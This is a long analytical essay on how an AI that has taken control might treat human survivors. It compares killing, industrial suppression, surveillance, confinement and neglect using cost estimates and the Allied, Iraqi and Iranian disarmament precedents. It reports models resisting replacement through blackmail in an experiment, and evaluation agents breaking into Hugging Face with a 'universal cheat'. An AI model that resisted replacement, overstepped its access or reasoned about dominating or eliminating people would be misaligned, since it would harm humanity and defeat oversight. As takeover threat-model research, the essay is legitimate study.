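A similar origin wouldn't guarantee cooperation either. Survivors might restore an old copy of the controlling AI that shared most of its goals. But in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models resisted replacement even when the replacement would have had the same goals, so two AIs with much in common might still treat each other as threats.

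AI agents have already worked together against the wishes of their developer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Cotra and colleagues investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, together with Redwood Research. They found that the agents had developed a "universal cheat".

This is weak evidence about how a controlling AI and a newcomer would behave, because the agents all came from one developer. A newcomer would probably have different makers and might want something that only one of the two AIs could have. A more useful test would put models from different developers together, give them conflicting goals and different amounts of power, and record whether the weaker ones joined the strongest, united against it or informed on each other.

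### When several AIs share control

If several AIs share control and come into conflict, a rival far too small to beat any of them might still matter, because it could help one beat another.

Suppose two AIs each hold 49.5% of all power, a human-built AI holds the remaining 1%, and any coalition with more than half wins. Any two of the three can then defeat the third. The smallest is therefore as valuable an ally as either of the others, and both have a reason to offer it an alliance.

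But this works only if the two large AIs are almost exactly matched, because the small AI can change the outcome only if its strength is greater than the gap between them. If one holds 50.5% and the other 48.5%, the small AI changes nothing. Survivors who used all the sunlight that reaches Earth would have less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so the large AIs would have to be equal to within about a billionth for that to decide the outcome. No two AIs would stay that evenly matched for long. The small AI would be more useful if it could offer something other than strength, such as knowledge of a flaw in one side's software or access to a site that the other side couldn't reach.

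One of the large AIs could also arm survivors. It might give them chips, weights or finished weapons and let them attack its competitor while it denied involvement. Survivors would then be dangerous long before they could make such things themselves. Closing the survivors' foundries wouldn't protect the other AI, because the supplies would come from outside. It would have to guard the border or threaten the supplier.

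Knowing this, the AIs might agree to keep humans out of their quarrels. The suppression argument is most plausible in this case. Two AIs that distrust each other need a rule that both can check, and they can confirm from orbit that a valley has no furnaces more easily than they can verify that none of its computers is running a smuggled program. Each might accept a complete ban on industry because the other would then have no excuse for a suspicious building. They could also build a third AI together, inspect its code, and have it police a modern human society for both of them. If they could trust it, they would not need the complete ban.

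Survivors could also be freer under several AIs than under one. In the invented example given at the start, suppression uses two parts per million of everything the AI wants and prevents an expected loss of ten parts per million, so a single AI would do it. If ten equal AIs shared the universe and each bore a tenth of the loss, an AI that acted alone would use two parts per million to avoid losing one. Each would want the others to do it, and none would unless they agreed to split the resources required.

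## What it costs to watch and restrain survivors

All the figures so far for the resources an AI would need for suppression or its alternatives are invented. Real estimates would help test the fourth premise, that prevention is worth the resources it takes, and the fifth, that no milder policy does as well. The people who disagree about this have mostly compared policies without using numbers.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares rated killing humans as easier than monitoring them well enough to detect and shut down attempts to build a second superintelligence, and he asked why an AI would leave clever antagonists behind it. A commenter who proposed several superintelligent police per human replied that the police would use little compared with the humans' own metabolism, "let alone a trillionth of the resources". The AI wouldn't have to invent anything, because the police would be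 extra copies of guards and robots it already had everywhere else. Someone who made the same proposal to Pace added that the AI could put controls in every computer and robot.

Soares and the commenter could both be right, because Soares compares watching people with killing them, while the commenter compares it with the AI's total resources. Killing people can be easier than watching them even if watching uses almost none of those resources. An AI that gains nothing from people's existence would do whatever is easier, but one with some reason to spare them only has to check that the reason outweighs the resources used to watch them.

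The commenter's comparison with human metabolism fails for today's hardware. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If each person had three police, each running on a chip that draws a kilowatt, like an H100 in a data centre, the police would use 30 times as much power as the person. The comparison would hold if the police were as efficient as a human brain, which needs 20 watts. The comparison with the AI's total resources holds easily. Three kilowatts for each of eight billion people is 24 trillion watts, or about six parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. A full trillionth would supply almost 48 kilowatts per person, leaving plenty of power to fly the drones.

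Suppose that a rival built by survivors would take the whole solar system. Policing is then worth the energy it uses if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than about one in 16 trillion. The threshold is the same if the AI also owns other galaxies, because policing and the solar system both become smaller shares of its total resources by the same factor. An AI could hardly be that sure that survivors were harmless, so the fourth premise seems to hold for any AI that can use the Sun's energy. But these police would let people keep their industry, and if they need so little of the AI's energy, the fifth premise is hard to defend.

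Christiano made a similar claim in the same thread. He thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep its chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity much below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. He gave no calculation, and he made an exception for weak AIs, which might find it hard to be sure that people weren't a threat without killing them.

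An AI that hasn't yet built anything in space would find it harder to supply the 24 trillion watts, which is more power than all of humanity uses today. But if only a million people survive, policing them would take three gigawatts, about three times the capacity of Colossus 2.

### What each policy needs

To restrain people, an AI needs sensors to notice what they are doing, analysis to work out what it means, and force to stop them. It needs less of each if it builds limits into the tools people use.

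| Policy | Sensors | Analysis | Force | Limits built into tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | A search of every refuge | Telling people from animals | Overwhelming, but only once | None |
| Industrial suppression | Heat and radio detectors, with patrols for small workshops | Very little, since any site above the level counts | Enough to wreck a workshop, again and again | None, since people have only simple tools |
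| Selective control | Cameras and meters around computers, laboratories and chip factories | A lot, since one machine can have safe and unsafe uses | Enough to stop a single project | Sealed chips that run only approved programs |
| Confinement | Detectors along the border | Little for vehicles, more for signals | Enough to stop a rocket or jam a transmitter | Optional |
| Reactive defence | Anything that would reveal an attack in time | The most, since the AI must judge whether a threat is real | Enough to defeat a finished weapon or a running AI | None |

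Neglect needs none of these, apart from whatever walls the AI puts around its own machines.

Built-in limits take little effort to enforce because they work when nobody is watching. But they apply only to tools that the AI supplies, so the AI would have to make all the advanced tools itself and stop anyone else from making them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks how governments could survive a discovery that made mass destruction easy. He thinks restricting materials works very well against some threats but fails if the ingredients are already everywhere. His example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries. A rival AI needs chips, which an AI in control could collect. A virus made with common laboratory equipment would be closer to Bostrom's example, so the AI would have to watch people as well as their supplies.

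*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers what a dominant institution would have to prevent to keep power for millions of years. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The institution might have to reliably prevent only extremely destructive capabilities and unauthorised travel to parts of space it doesn't yet govern. Replacing the whole population with loyal AIs would also work, but Finnveden and his co-authors consider that far more than stability requires. They think even having one AI constantly watch each person is probably excessive. They are writing about institutions that people set up using AIs they have learned to align, and they expressly exclude the world after an AI takeover. Their point about how little an institution has to forbid also applies to a controlling AI, as long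 as its guards are loyal.

### Watching for forges and watching everything

An AI that only wanted to find industry could do most of the searching from orbit. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. An image of all of it, with one pixel for every ten-metre square, would have 1.5 trillion pixels and take up about 4.5 terabytes. The AI could take one every day and store each on a single hard drive. A camera on every person, recording one megabit of video per second, would produce about 20 million times as much data per day.

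That ratio is huge, but both amounts are tiny. If an AI has the Sun's output, satellites that look for furnaces use practically none of it, and three police per person use six parts in 100 trillion. As before, let *b* be the extra value that the AI sees in people having industry, as a share of everything it hopes to secure. If *b* is at least a tenth of a trillionth, it outweighs the saving from watching only for furnaces.

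Keeping people below an Iron Age level may not reduce the surveillance the AI needs. A satellite can find an ironworks, but a smith's small charcoal hearth under a roof looks much like a family's cooking fire. To find such hearths, the AI would need machines on the ground in every village, and a drone that can recognise a hidden hearth can also recognise a computer. Even a perfect ban on hearths would miss salvaged chips in a cellar. If the AI thinks those chips carry more than a one in 16 trillion chance of losing it the solar system, it has reason to watch for them too. Once it watches closely enough to find them, it gains very little by also banning forges.

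### A price for watching everyone

Bostrom's paper describes how human technology might make complete surveillance possible. In his "High-tech Panopticon," everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The authorities could see what people typed and what was on their screens, so they wouldn't have to break any codes. The same access would help an AI check whether a hospital computer was storing X-rays or training a rival AI.

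Bostrom assumes, rather than estimates, that the cost of surveillance falls to around $140 per person per year, and says that monitoring the whole world would then take less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1% only if GDP is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, it was a little over 1.2% of GDP in 2019 and is roughly 1% today.

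Prices from about the time he wrote suggest $140 was too low. World After Capital's *Informational Freedom* says a capable smartphone cost less than $100 to make, and mobile data cost as little as $0.10 per gigabyte where competition was strong. At that price, a tag that sent one megabit of video per second would use about 11 gigabytes a day, costing nearly $400 a year. If the tag analysed its own video and sent only one minute in a hundred, the data would cost about $4 a year. These data prices are retail, and an AI that owned the network would have to supply only the equipment and power.

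Analysis was much more expensive. Finnveden and colleagues report that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which they think probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone would have cost about seven times gross world product. They cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years of such declines, a watcher would cost between $290 and $15,000 a year. The supply of chips is another limit. If one H100 can run one watcher, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that now exist could provide one for every 400 people. Simple software would have to do most of the watching and pass uncertain cases to these watchers.

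An AI with only human technology could probably still watch and restrain survivors. If it devotes 1% of its output to surveillance for ten years, its growth slows by about 1%, which puts it about five weeks behind. On Nesov's figures for how quickly galaxies move out of reach, that delay would lose it about one galaxy in every 100 billion. But an AI fighting another AI might not be able to spare five weeks. Christiano points out that a few days' delay hardly matters to a society of AIs as a whole, but could give one side in a conflict a much larger share of everything.

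### Why a weak AI might prefer a crude ban

Watching people is useful only if the AI can tell real plots from harmless activity. If it checks a million people once a day and wrongly flags one harmless person in 10,000, it gets 100 false alarms a day. If there is one real plot a year, that is about 36,500 false alarms for every real plot.

A capable AI with a drone in the room can check an alarm by looking again, asking a question or opening the machine. A weak AI with a few drones for a whole continent can't check every alarm, so it has to ignore most of them or destroy whatever set them off. Bostrom imagines that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. An AI that cared very little about people would accept a far worse ratio.

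A crude ban avoids this problem by forbidding the harmless cases too. If nobody may own a computer, the AI doesn't need to know what any computer is for. Alarms should also become rarer, because people stop building things that the AI always destroys.

The AI could only enforce a ban on activity its sensors can detect, so it might have to ban technology much simpler than the kind it fears. From orbit, a town with electric light looks very different from a town without it, but a town with computers looks much like one that has only lamps and refrigerators. An AI that relied on satellites might therefore forbid electricity even if it was worried only about chips. A ban on ironworking would be harder to explain, since forges don't make computers easier to hide.

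This is the best resource-based argument for suppression, but it applies to an AI that can't deploy many guards. Such an AI is also the least likely to find every small workshop. As its industry grows, it can replace the crude ban with closer inspection. Whether it does depends on whether it values people having industry.

### Keeping guard for billions of years

Pace wasn't sure that drone police could contain people for 10³⁶ years, and even a small chance of failure adds up over a long enough time. If a guard has the same chance *q* of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once in *n* years is

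1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the yearly chance of failure, *q*, is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure over a million years is about 63%. To keep the total risk to 1% over the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, the AI would need a *q* of about two in a trillion. To do the same over 10³⁶ years, it would need a *q* of about one in 10³⁸.

*AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, or about one in a million per year. An AI should face a lower risk than that. The worst asteroid impacts and eruptions endanger people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight for a few years, and an AI could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

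The yearly chance of failure could also fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could make itself stable for a few decades, then use those decades to make itself stable for a few centuries, and so on. If the yearly chance starts at one in a million and falls steadily, halving every thousand years, the total chance of failure never exceeds about 0.14%, however long the AI keeps guard. The yearly chance probably couldn't keep halving forever, but most of the risk in this example comes in the first few thousand years.

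Backup guards would help too. Suppose three guards watch the same people, and each breaks down about once in a thousand years and takes a day to repair. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all three will ever be down at the same time in five billion years is about one in 9,000. But as Soares's remark about clever antagonists suggests, survivors trying to escape will look for a flaw that all three guards share rather than wait for independent breakdowns. Three identical guards would be no safer than one against such a flaw.

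Even if every guard fails, the AI loses nothing unless survivors notice, build something dangerous before the guards return, and do serious harm with it. If the guards have a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, one failure in a thousand lets someone finish a rival, and one such rival in a thousand does serious damage, then the yearly risk of serious damage is one in a trillion. Over five billion years, the total risk is about 0.5%.

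Suppression has a real advantage because how far survivors get during a lapse depends on where they start. People with a modern economy but no chips might need about ten years to build a rival, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that rebuilding the infrastructure would take a decade or more. People with hand tools would need at least a century. If the chance of a lapse is one in a million each year, the AI should expect about 5,000 lapses before the Sun dies. If lapses last a year on average and end at random, there is about a 20% chance that at least one lasts ten years, and practically no chance that any lasts a century.

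If the average lapse lasts only a month, neither group has a realistic chance of finishing. Suppression therefore adds protection only if the AI's guards can fail for about a year at a time, perhaps because of a war between AIs or a flaw in all the guards' software. The ten-year figure also depends on survivors starting with no chips. If the AI had given them sealed hospital computers, they might break the seals and wire the machines together within weeks, so the AI has a good reason not to hand over the hardware.

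### Whether the guards stay loyal

A guard that changes its mind is more dangerous than one that breaks down, because it could help survivors without the AI knowing. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution run by AGI could largely prevent this. It could store its goals as data, or as a complete AI mind that it could restart and question about new situations. If it keeps several copies and corrects any that differ from the majority, the chance of a lasting error falls exponentially as it adds copies. *Weak Point in “Most Important Century”: Lock-in* (Karnofsky, 2021) relies on the same method. Karnofsky thinks a society could stay stable for billions of years if enough of it were digital, although he considers this one of the weaker points in the series, which he published on his blog, Cold Takes.

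Copying protects what the AI has stored, but guards also have to learn about the world, and learning might change what they want. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests often resetting them to a version the institution has tested. Copies that haven't seen the new information could check the decisions of those that have, and AIs with slightly different experiences could vote. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. Leaving aliens aside, they also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Among outside threats, they are least sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if one institution ran everything.

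A controlling AI couldn't assume that each new guard it built would share its goals. It would exist because people had failed to make an AI that shared theirs. Unlike people, it could copy itself exactly, but the copies would still learn different things in different places. Soon after a takeover, it might not understand its own workings well enough to test the copies.

*AGI and Lock-in* also describes how an institution that feared drift could halt technological progress altogether, so that it never faced a dilemma it hadn't considered in advance. Finnveden and colleagues don't think technology by itself is very likely to change an AI's values, and they warn that an institution that stopped too early might never be able to leave Earth. An AI could avoid that by freezing only the survivors' technology. Its guards could then be simple machines that detected smoke and wires and never learned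 anything. Their values would be much less likely to drift than those of an inspector that had to understand every new program people wrote.

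## How states have kept defeated or rival powers from rebuilding

Governments with the power to hold back another country's industry have several times had to decide how much of it to forbid. None was as dominant as an AI in control would be, but all feared an enemy that might rebuild. The Allies faced this decision with Germany after each world war, and Iraq and Iran are more recent cases.

### Germany after 1919

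The Allies disarmed Germany after the First World War, although they had not fought the war for that purpose. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) traces the policy largely to British electoral politics. David Lloyd George was campaigning to abolish Britain's large conscript army, and he could bring the troops home sooner if Germany had little left to fight with. France wanted to keep Germany weak permanently.

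The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. It banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons, and allowed only factories approved by the Allies to make arms. An Allied committee had proposed destroying Germany's whole military-industrial capacity, but the Americans objected. The treaty let civilian industry continue and selectively controlled weapons, much as an AI might selectively control computer chips.

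Allied inspectors had the right to go "to any point whatever in German territory". About 400 officers and 1,000 other staff carried out 33,381 inspections between 1919 and 1927. By spring 1922, Germany had destroyed nearly 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft, according to newspaper figures that Tanner quotes. TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought* adds that the Allies supervised 7,000 factories.

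The inspectors also missed a good deal. German liaison officers warned people at the sites in advance, and weapons were secretly moved between depots. In one factory, 600 gun barrels turned up behind secret walls. The larger gaps were where the inspectors had no power to look. The treaty set no limit on military spending, so Germany invested heavily in weapons research. The treaty forbade Germans to train abroad, but the army trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan, both in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go.

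Even so, a general inspection in the mid-1920s, with more than 2,000 site visits, found that Germany had complied with 95% of the terms. The work was also cheap, and Germany paid for it. The U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* puts the upkeep of the military commission at 21.8 million gold marks, or about 650 marks per inspection. Tanner's total for all the inspections is over 38 million by 1924.

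The inspections in Germany ended because the Allies no longer agreed about them. The United States had refused to take part. Britain came to resent French control of the commission, and in 1923 the Allies changed its voting rule from a majority to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto and slowed the work. J. H. Morgan, a British member, claimed the Allies gave up the commission, despite known violations, in exchange for the Locarno pact of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders. The inspectors left in early 1927. By 1932 Germany was rearming more or less openly, and in 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland.

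The book *German Disarmament After World War I* argues that the inspectors did destroy Germany's ability to threaten Europe, though some historians call the effort to disarm Germany a failure. The dates support the book's argument, since Germany became dangerous again only after the inspectors had left. Better inspectors would have found more gun barrels, but this would have changed little once no government was willing to act on what they found.

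### Germany after 1945

The victors of 1945 came closer to suppressing German industry. In 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the American treasury secretary, proposed turning Germany into a mainly agricultural country. The occupying powers did not go that far, but in March 1946 they agreed to hold German industry to about half its 1938 level. They capped steel output at 5.8 million tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of what Germany had made before the war, and planned to dismantle many surplus factories. The agreement also barred Germany from making aircraft, seagoing ships, radio transmitters and aluminium.

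This plan lasted 17 months. In August 1947 the United States and Britain raised the steel limit in their zones of Germany to 10.7 million tonnes and let industry there return to roughly its 1936 level.

The United States and Britain had found that a poor Germany was expensive. Their zones could not grow enough food or export enough to buy it, so American and British taxpayers were paying for the rest. Former president Herbert Hoover toured the country and reported in March 1947 that nobody could make it a pastoral state without killing or moving 25 million people. The rest of western Europe also needed German coal and machinery to recover. Both governments had also begun to fear the Soviet Union more than they feared Germany.

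The last of these reasons eventually ended disarmament too. Tanner writes that the shock of the Korean War in 1950 convinced Western governments to rearm West Germany because they needed its soldiers. They replaced the limits on industry with narrower controls on weapons, and West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The controls on its rearmament lasted until 1986.

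The Allies could rely on narrow controls more easily after 1945 than in 1919 because they had occupied all of Germany and kept troops there, who could see what factories were making. An AI with guards everywhere would be in a similar position, but unlike the Allies, it would not need German soldiers or coal.

### Iraq from 1981 to 2003

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was nearly finished. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

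People still argue about whether the strike helped. Its defenders say that without it, Saddam Hussein might have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics say that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium and that French technicians and international inspectors were on site. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapon before the strike, and that the strike led it to start a secret programme. That programme used enriched uranium, which was slower and harder than using plutonium, but inspectors didn't know about it.

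Both sides may be partly right, because the strike could have closed off one route while giving Iraq a stronger reason to take another. Comparing the delay with the added effort requires knowing how fast Iraq would have moved without the strike, which nobody can observe.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations required it to give up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. Tanner notes that UN inspectors carried out the disarmament measures in Iraq, whereas the Allies at Versailles had left Germany to destroy its own weapons. The inspectors uncovered Iraq's uranium programme, including sites that the coalition had not known to bomb. By the time they left in 1998, they had overseen the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 48 long-range missiles.

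This ban was narrow, but the UN enforced it with an embargo on nearly all trade, which badly damaged ordinary life. A policy that forbids only weapons can still leave people poor if the punishment for evading it falls on the whole economy.

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it still had banned weapons. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles. They reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, although Saddam hoped to resume his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The inspections had worked much better than the invaders believed. But Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone.

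### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined during the 12-day campaign. They aimed to stop Iran from being able to build a nuclear bomb.

According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, the strikes on Iran probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges that were enriching uranium at Natanz and Fordow. They also wrecked Iran's only plant for converting uranium to gas and probably its only mill for uranium ore. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. But Iran had nearly 4,000 more centrifuges that were not running at the time, some of which may be salvageable, and it has probably trained many more scientists.

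Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors believe much of it lies deep in the ruins at Isfahan. American intelligence agencies watch the site and say with high confidence that they would detect an attempt to dig it out.

Nobody outside Iran can confirm any of this on the ground. International guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since the war. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency had to turn to commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels but not what the vehicles were carrying.

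The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, and Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* says destroying the nuclear programme was again a key objective. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to*). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by mid-November inspectors had still never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first bombs fell.

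The strikes on Iran destroyed a lot of equipment but left the attackers knowing much less about what remained. Iran may be years from a nuclear weapon, or it may have hidden material elsewhere. The public evidence from late 2026 fits either possibility.

### Threatening to sabotage superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar preventive reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of a superintelligence, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. States would sabotage a project that came too close, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, going as far as bombing data centres. If every state expects this, each has a reason not to seek sole control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured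 destruction.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, where a large fleet of AIs designs its own successors. Their proposal leaves most computing alone. They compare the policy to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The main criticism is that states can't see each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are easy to count but may be a poor guide to how close a project is to superintelligence, since a better algorithm can matter as much. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed far less hardware than its American competitors. A state could lose everything if it misses a rival's breakthrough, or start a war if it mistakes an ordinary cloud-computing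 project for work on superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They think automated research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the threats would be credible. A state could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere, and attacking the data centres might bring retaliation, possibly nuclear.

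A controlling AI would have little retaliation to fear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A state is indifferent between striking first and waiting when the prize for a successful strike is

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it doesn't, and *I* is a fixed cost. If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and the strike has an even chance, the prize has to be worth 102. If the enemy can't hit back at all, so that *D* is zero and π is 1, a prize of 1 is enough. Fear of retaliation is one reason why the great powers have left each other's industry standing, and that reason wouldn't protect survivors.

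In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer to make a country's own AI systems resilient rather than threaten anyone else's. The equivalent for an AI in control would be to harden its own machines.

### What would carry over to an AI

In all these cases the lasting restrictions were on weapons or the means of making them. The occupiers of Germany limited industry broadly at first but soon loosened the limits, and the embargo on Iraq was meant to enforce a narrower ban. However, states had reasons for restraint that an AI might lack, so their preference for narrow bans is only weak evidence about what an AI would choose.

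West Germany got its steelworks back mainly because its occupiers wanted steel, trade and eventually soldiers. An AI that still depended on human workers would have a similar motive to let them rebuild. A self-sufficient AI would not, so it might leave a limit like the one of 1946 in place forever. Hoover's objection would matter to an AI only if it cared about the deaths.

An AI also has no voters who want the troops home, and if it rules alone, it has no great-power rival to arm survivors or give them somewhere to train. These pressures ended the inspections in Germany even though Germany was paying for them, so an AI could probably enforce a narrow ban much longer than the Allies did. A group of AIs would be less secure. If they needed unanimity to act, as the Allied commission did after 1923, a single AI that gained from human industry could block enforcement.

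Inspectors in Germany, Iraq and Iran all depended on governments that could delay them, mislead them or shut them out. An AI could place its own sensors without permission. A weak AI might still, like the United States in 2003, be unable to tell whether a narrow ban had worked and be tempted to do something much harsher. If it bombed a workshop, it would also have to expect people to build the next one underground.

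In a criticism of Hendrycks and his co-authors, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out another difficulty for threats: a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Survivors would reason the same way if the AI only ever destroyed what they had built. Suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of escaping notice and is worth 100 to them if it does. Ignoring the effort of building it, they should try unless the punishment for being caught is worse than a loss of about 11.

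In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and Tanner credits the ultimatum with much of Germany's compliance that year. The threat worked because Germany had the Ruhr to lose. An AI that let people have power stations and hospitals could likewise threaten to switch them off. If it had already reduced people to hand tools, it would have little left to threaten except their lives.

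## Suppression compared with neglect, containment and killing

To choose a policy, an AI would compare what each one costs to run, how much danger it leaves, and what it takes from people, if the AI values them at all. As before, measure everything as a share of the total value that the AI hopes to secure. For any policy *i*, let *c*ᵢ be its running cost, *r*ᵢ the chance that survivors do serious damage under it, *d* the share lost if they do, and *v*ᵢ the value that the AI forfeits through what the policy does to people. Its total loss is

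*L*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ × *d* + *v*ᵢ.

Here *a* is again the value the AI places on humans existing, and *b* is the extra value it sees in their industry. The AI loses *a* + *b* if it kills everyone and *b* if it suppresses technology. It loses neither under neglect or containment, as long as people can still build. Neglect takes no ongoing resources but leaves the full danger *p*.

The AI chooses suppression only if suppression has a lower total than every alternative. Below, s stands for suppression, m for a milder policy and k for killing.

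| Alternative | Suppression is better if |
|---|---|
| Neglect | *c*ₛ + *b* < (*p* − *r*ₛ) × *d* |
| Selective control, confinement or reactive defence | *c*ₛ − *c*ₘ + *b* < (*r*ₘ − *r*ₛ) × *d* |
| Killing | *a* > (*c*ₛ − *c*ₖ) + (*r*ₛ − *r*ₖ) × *d* |

Suppression can't remove more danger than the milder policy leaves. If *b* is greater than *c*ₘ + *r*ₘ × *d*, the milder policy is better even if suppression is perfectly safe and takes no effort.

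The sum assumes that the AI cares only about expected value. An AI that especially wanted to avoid losing everything would act as though *d* were larger.

### Christiano's figures and the reply to them

Replying to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano claimed that a trillionth of an AI's resources could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. He guessed that killing people would gain the AI only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. With amounts this small, he thought, even a tiny preference about what happens to humans would decide what the AI did. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year. He thought the crux of the debate was whether an AI would care even that much, and complained that Soares had not addressed it.

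If everything is at stake and his two limits are the actual values, guarding people loses the AI 1.001 billionths, nearly all of it from the remaining danger rather than the guards. Sparing them might lose it another billionth in resources. The AI would therefore let humans live if it valued them at more than about two billionths, and kill them if it slightly preferred them gone.

The worried commenter under Cotra's post would object that all that matters is which option uses fewer resources. If guarding people took two trillionths of an AI's resources and killing them took one, an AI indifferent to them would kill them, even though both amounts are tiny.

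The objection is correct about an indifferent AI, for which *a* and *b* are zero. Soares later added a line to his post saying it was about an AI "truly indifferent to humanity", so Christiano's figures don't refute the post, but they do show how little an AI would have to care about humans for it not to apply. An indifferent AI would suppress industry only if that were easier than killing. This might be true if the last survivors were hidden so well that finding them all would take more effort than striking every furnace they lit.

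Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion about tiny preferences. In his model, an AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and human welfare, and the weight on human welfare, α, measures how aligned it is. Once the AI no longer needs people, it leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if

α ≥ κ*x* / (κ*x* + *h*),

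where *x* is the share of resources that people need for this, κ is the output the AI gets from each unit of resources, and *h* is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in his units. If people need a trillionth of all resources and κ is 1, α has to be at least 1.6 trillionths. If κ is a trillion, it has to be at least 0.61, and it approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable still.

Christiano and Mohseni assume different things about how an AI's concern for people would scale. Christiano has in mind an AI that would give up a fixed share of whatever it has, as people do for wildlife, and so would spare humans however capable it became. Mohseni's result about near-perfect alignment assumes insatiable goals, meaning that what the AI can get from an extra unit of resources grows without limit compared with what people get from it. Such an AI might value all of humanity as much as a trillion paperclips,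 and would stop sparing people once it could make more than a trillion from the resources they needed. Mohseni accepts that his assumption could be false. Nobody knows which kind of concern, if either, training would produce.

### Three cases

Soon after a takeover, a rival could take everything the AI hopes to own, so *d* is 1. Removing a one-in-a-billion risk is then worth a billionth of everything. If prevention uses a trillionth, it saves a thousand times what it uses, and neglect is clearly worse. On Nesov's figures for how quickly galaxies move out of reach, the AI would lose a trillionth by delaying its expansion for about four days, and a billionth by delaying for roughly a decade. The AI could therefore delay for years to remove a risk that most people would ignore, and still gain overall.

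The result changes once the AI's probes have left and a rival on Earth can take only the solar system. With some four billion reachable galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a trillionth of everything is about 400 million stars. If prevention still takes that share, neglect is much better, because no AI would give up 400 million stars to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing one.

But guards in the solar system wouldn't use resources from other galaxies, and if they need only a trillionth of the solar system's resources, guarding is as worthwhile as before. So neglect is the better choice in this case only if guarding survivors takes something that the AI needs elsewhere, or if the AI has no further use for the solar system.

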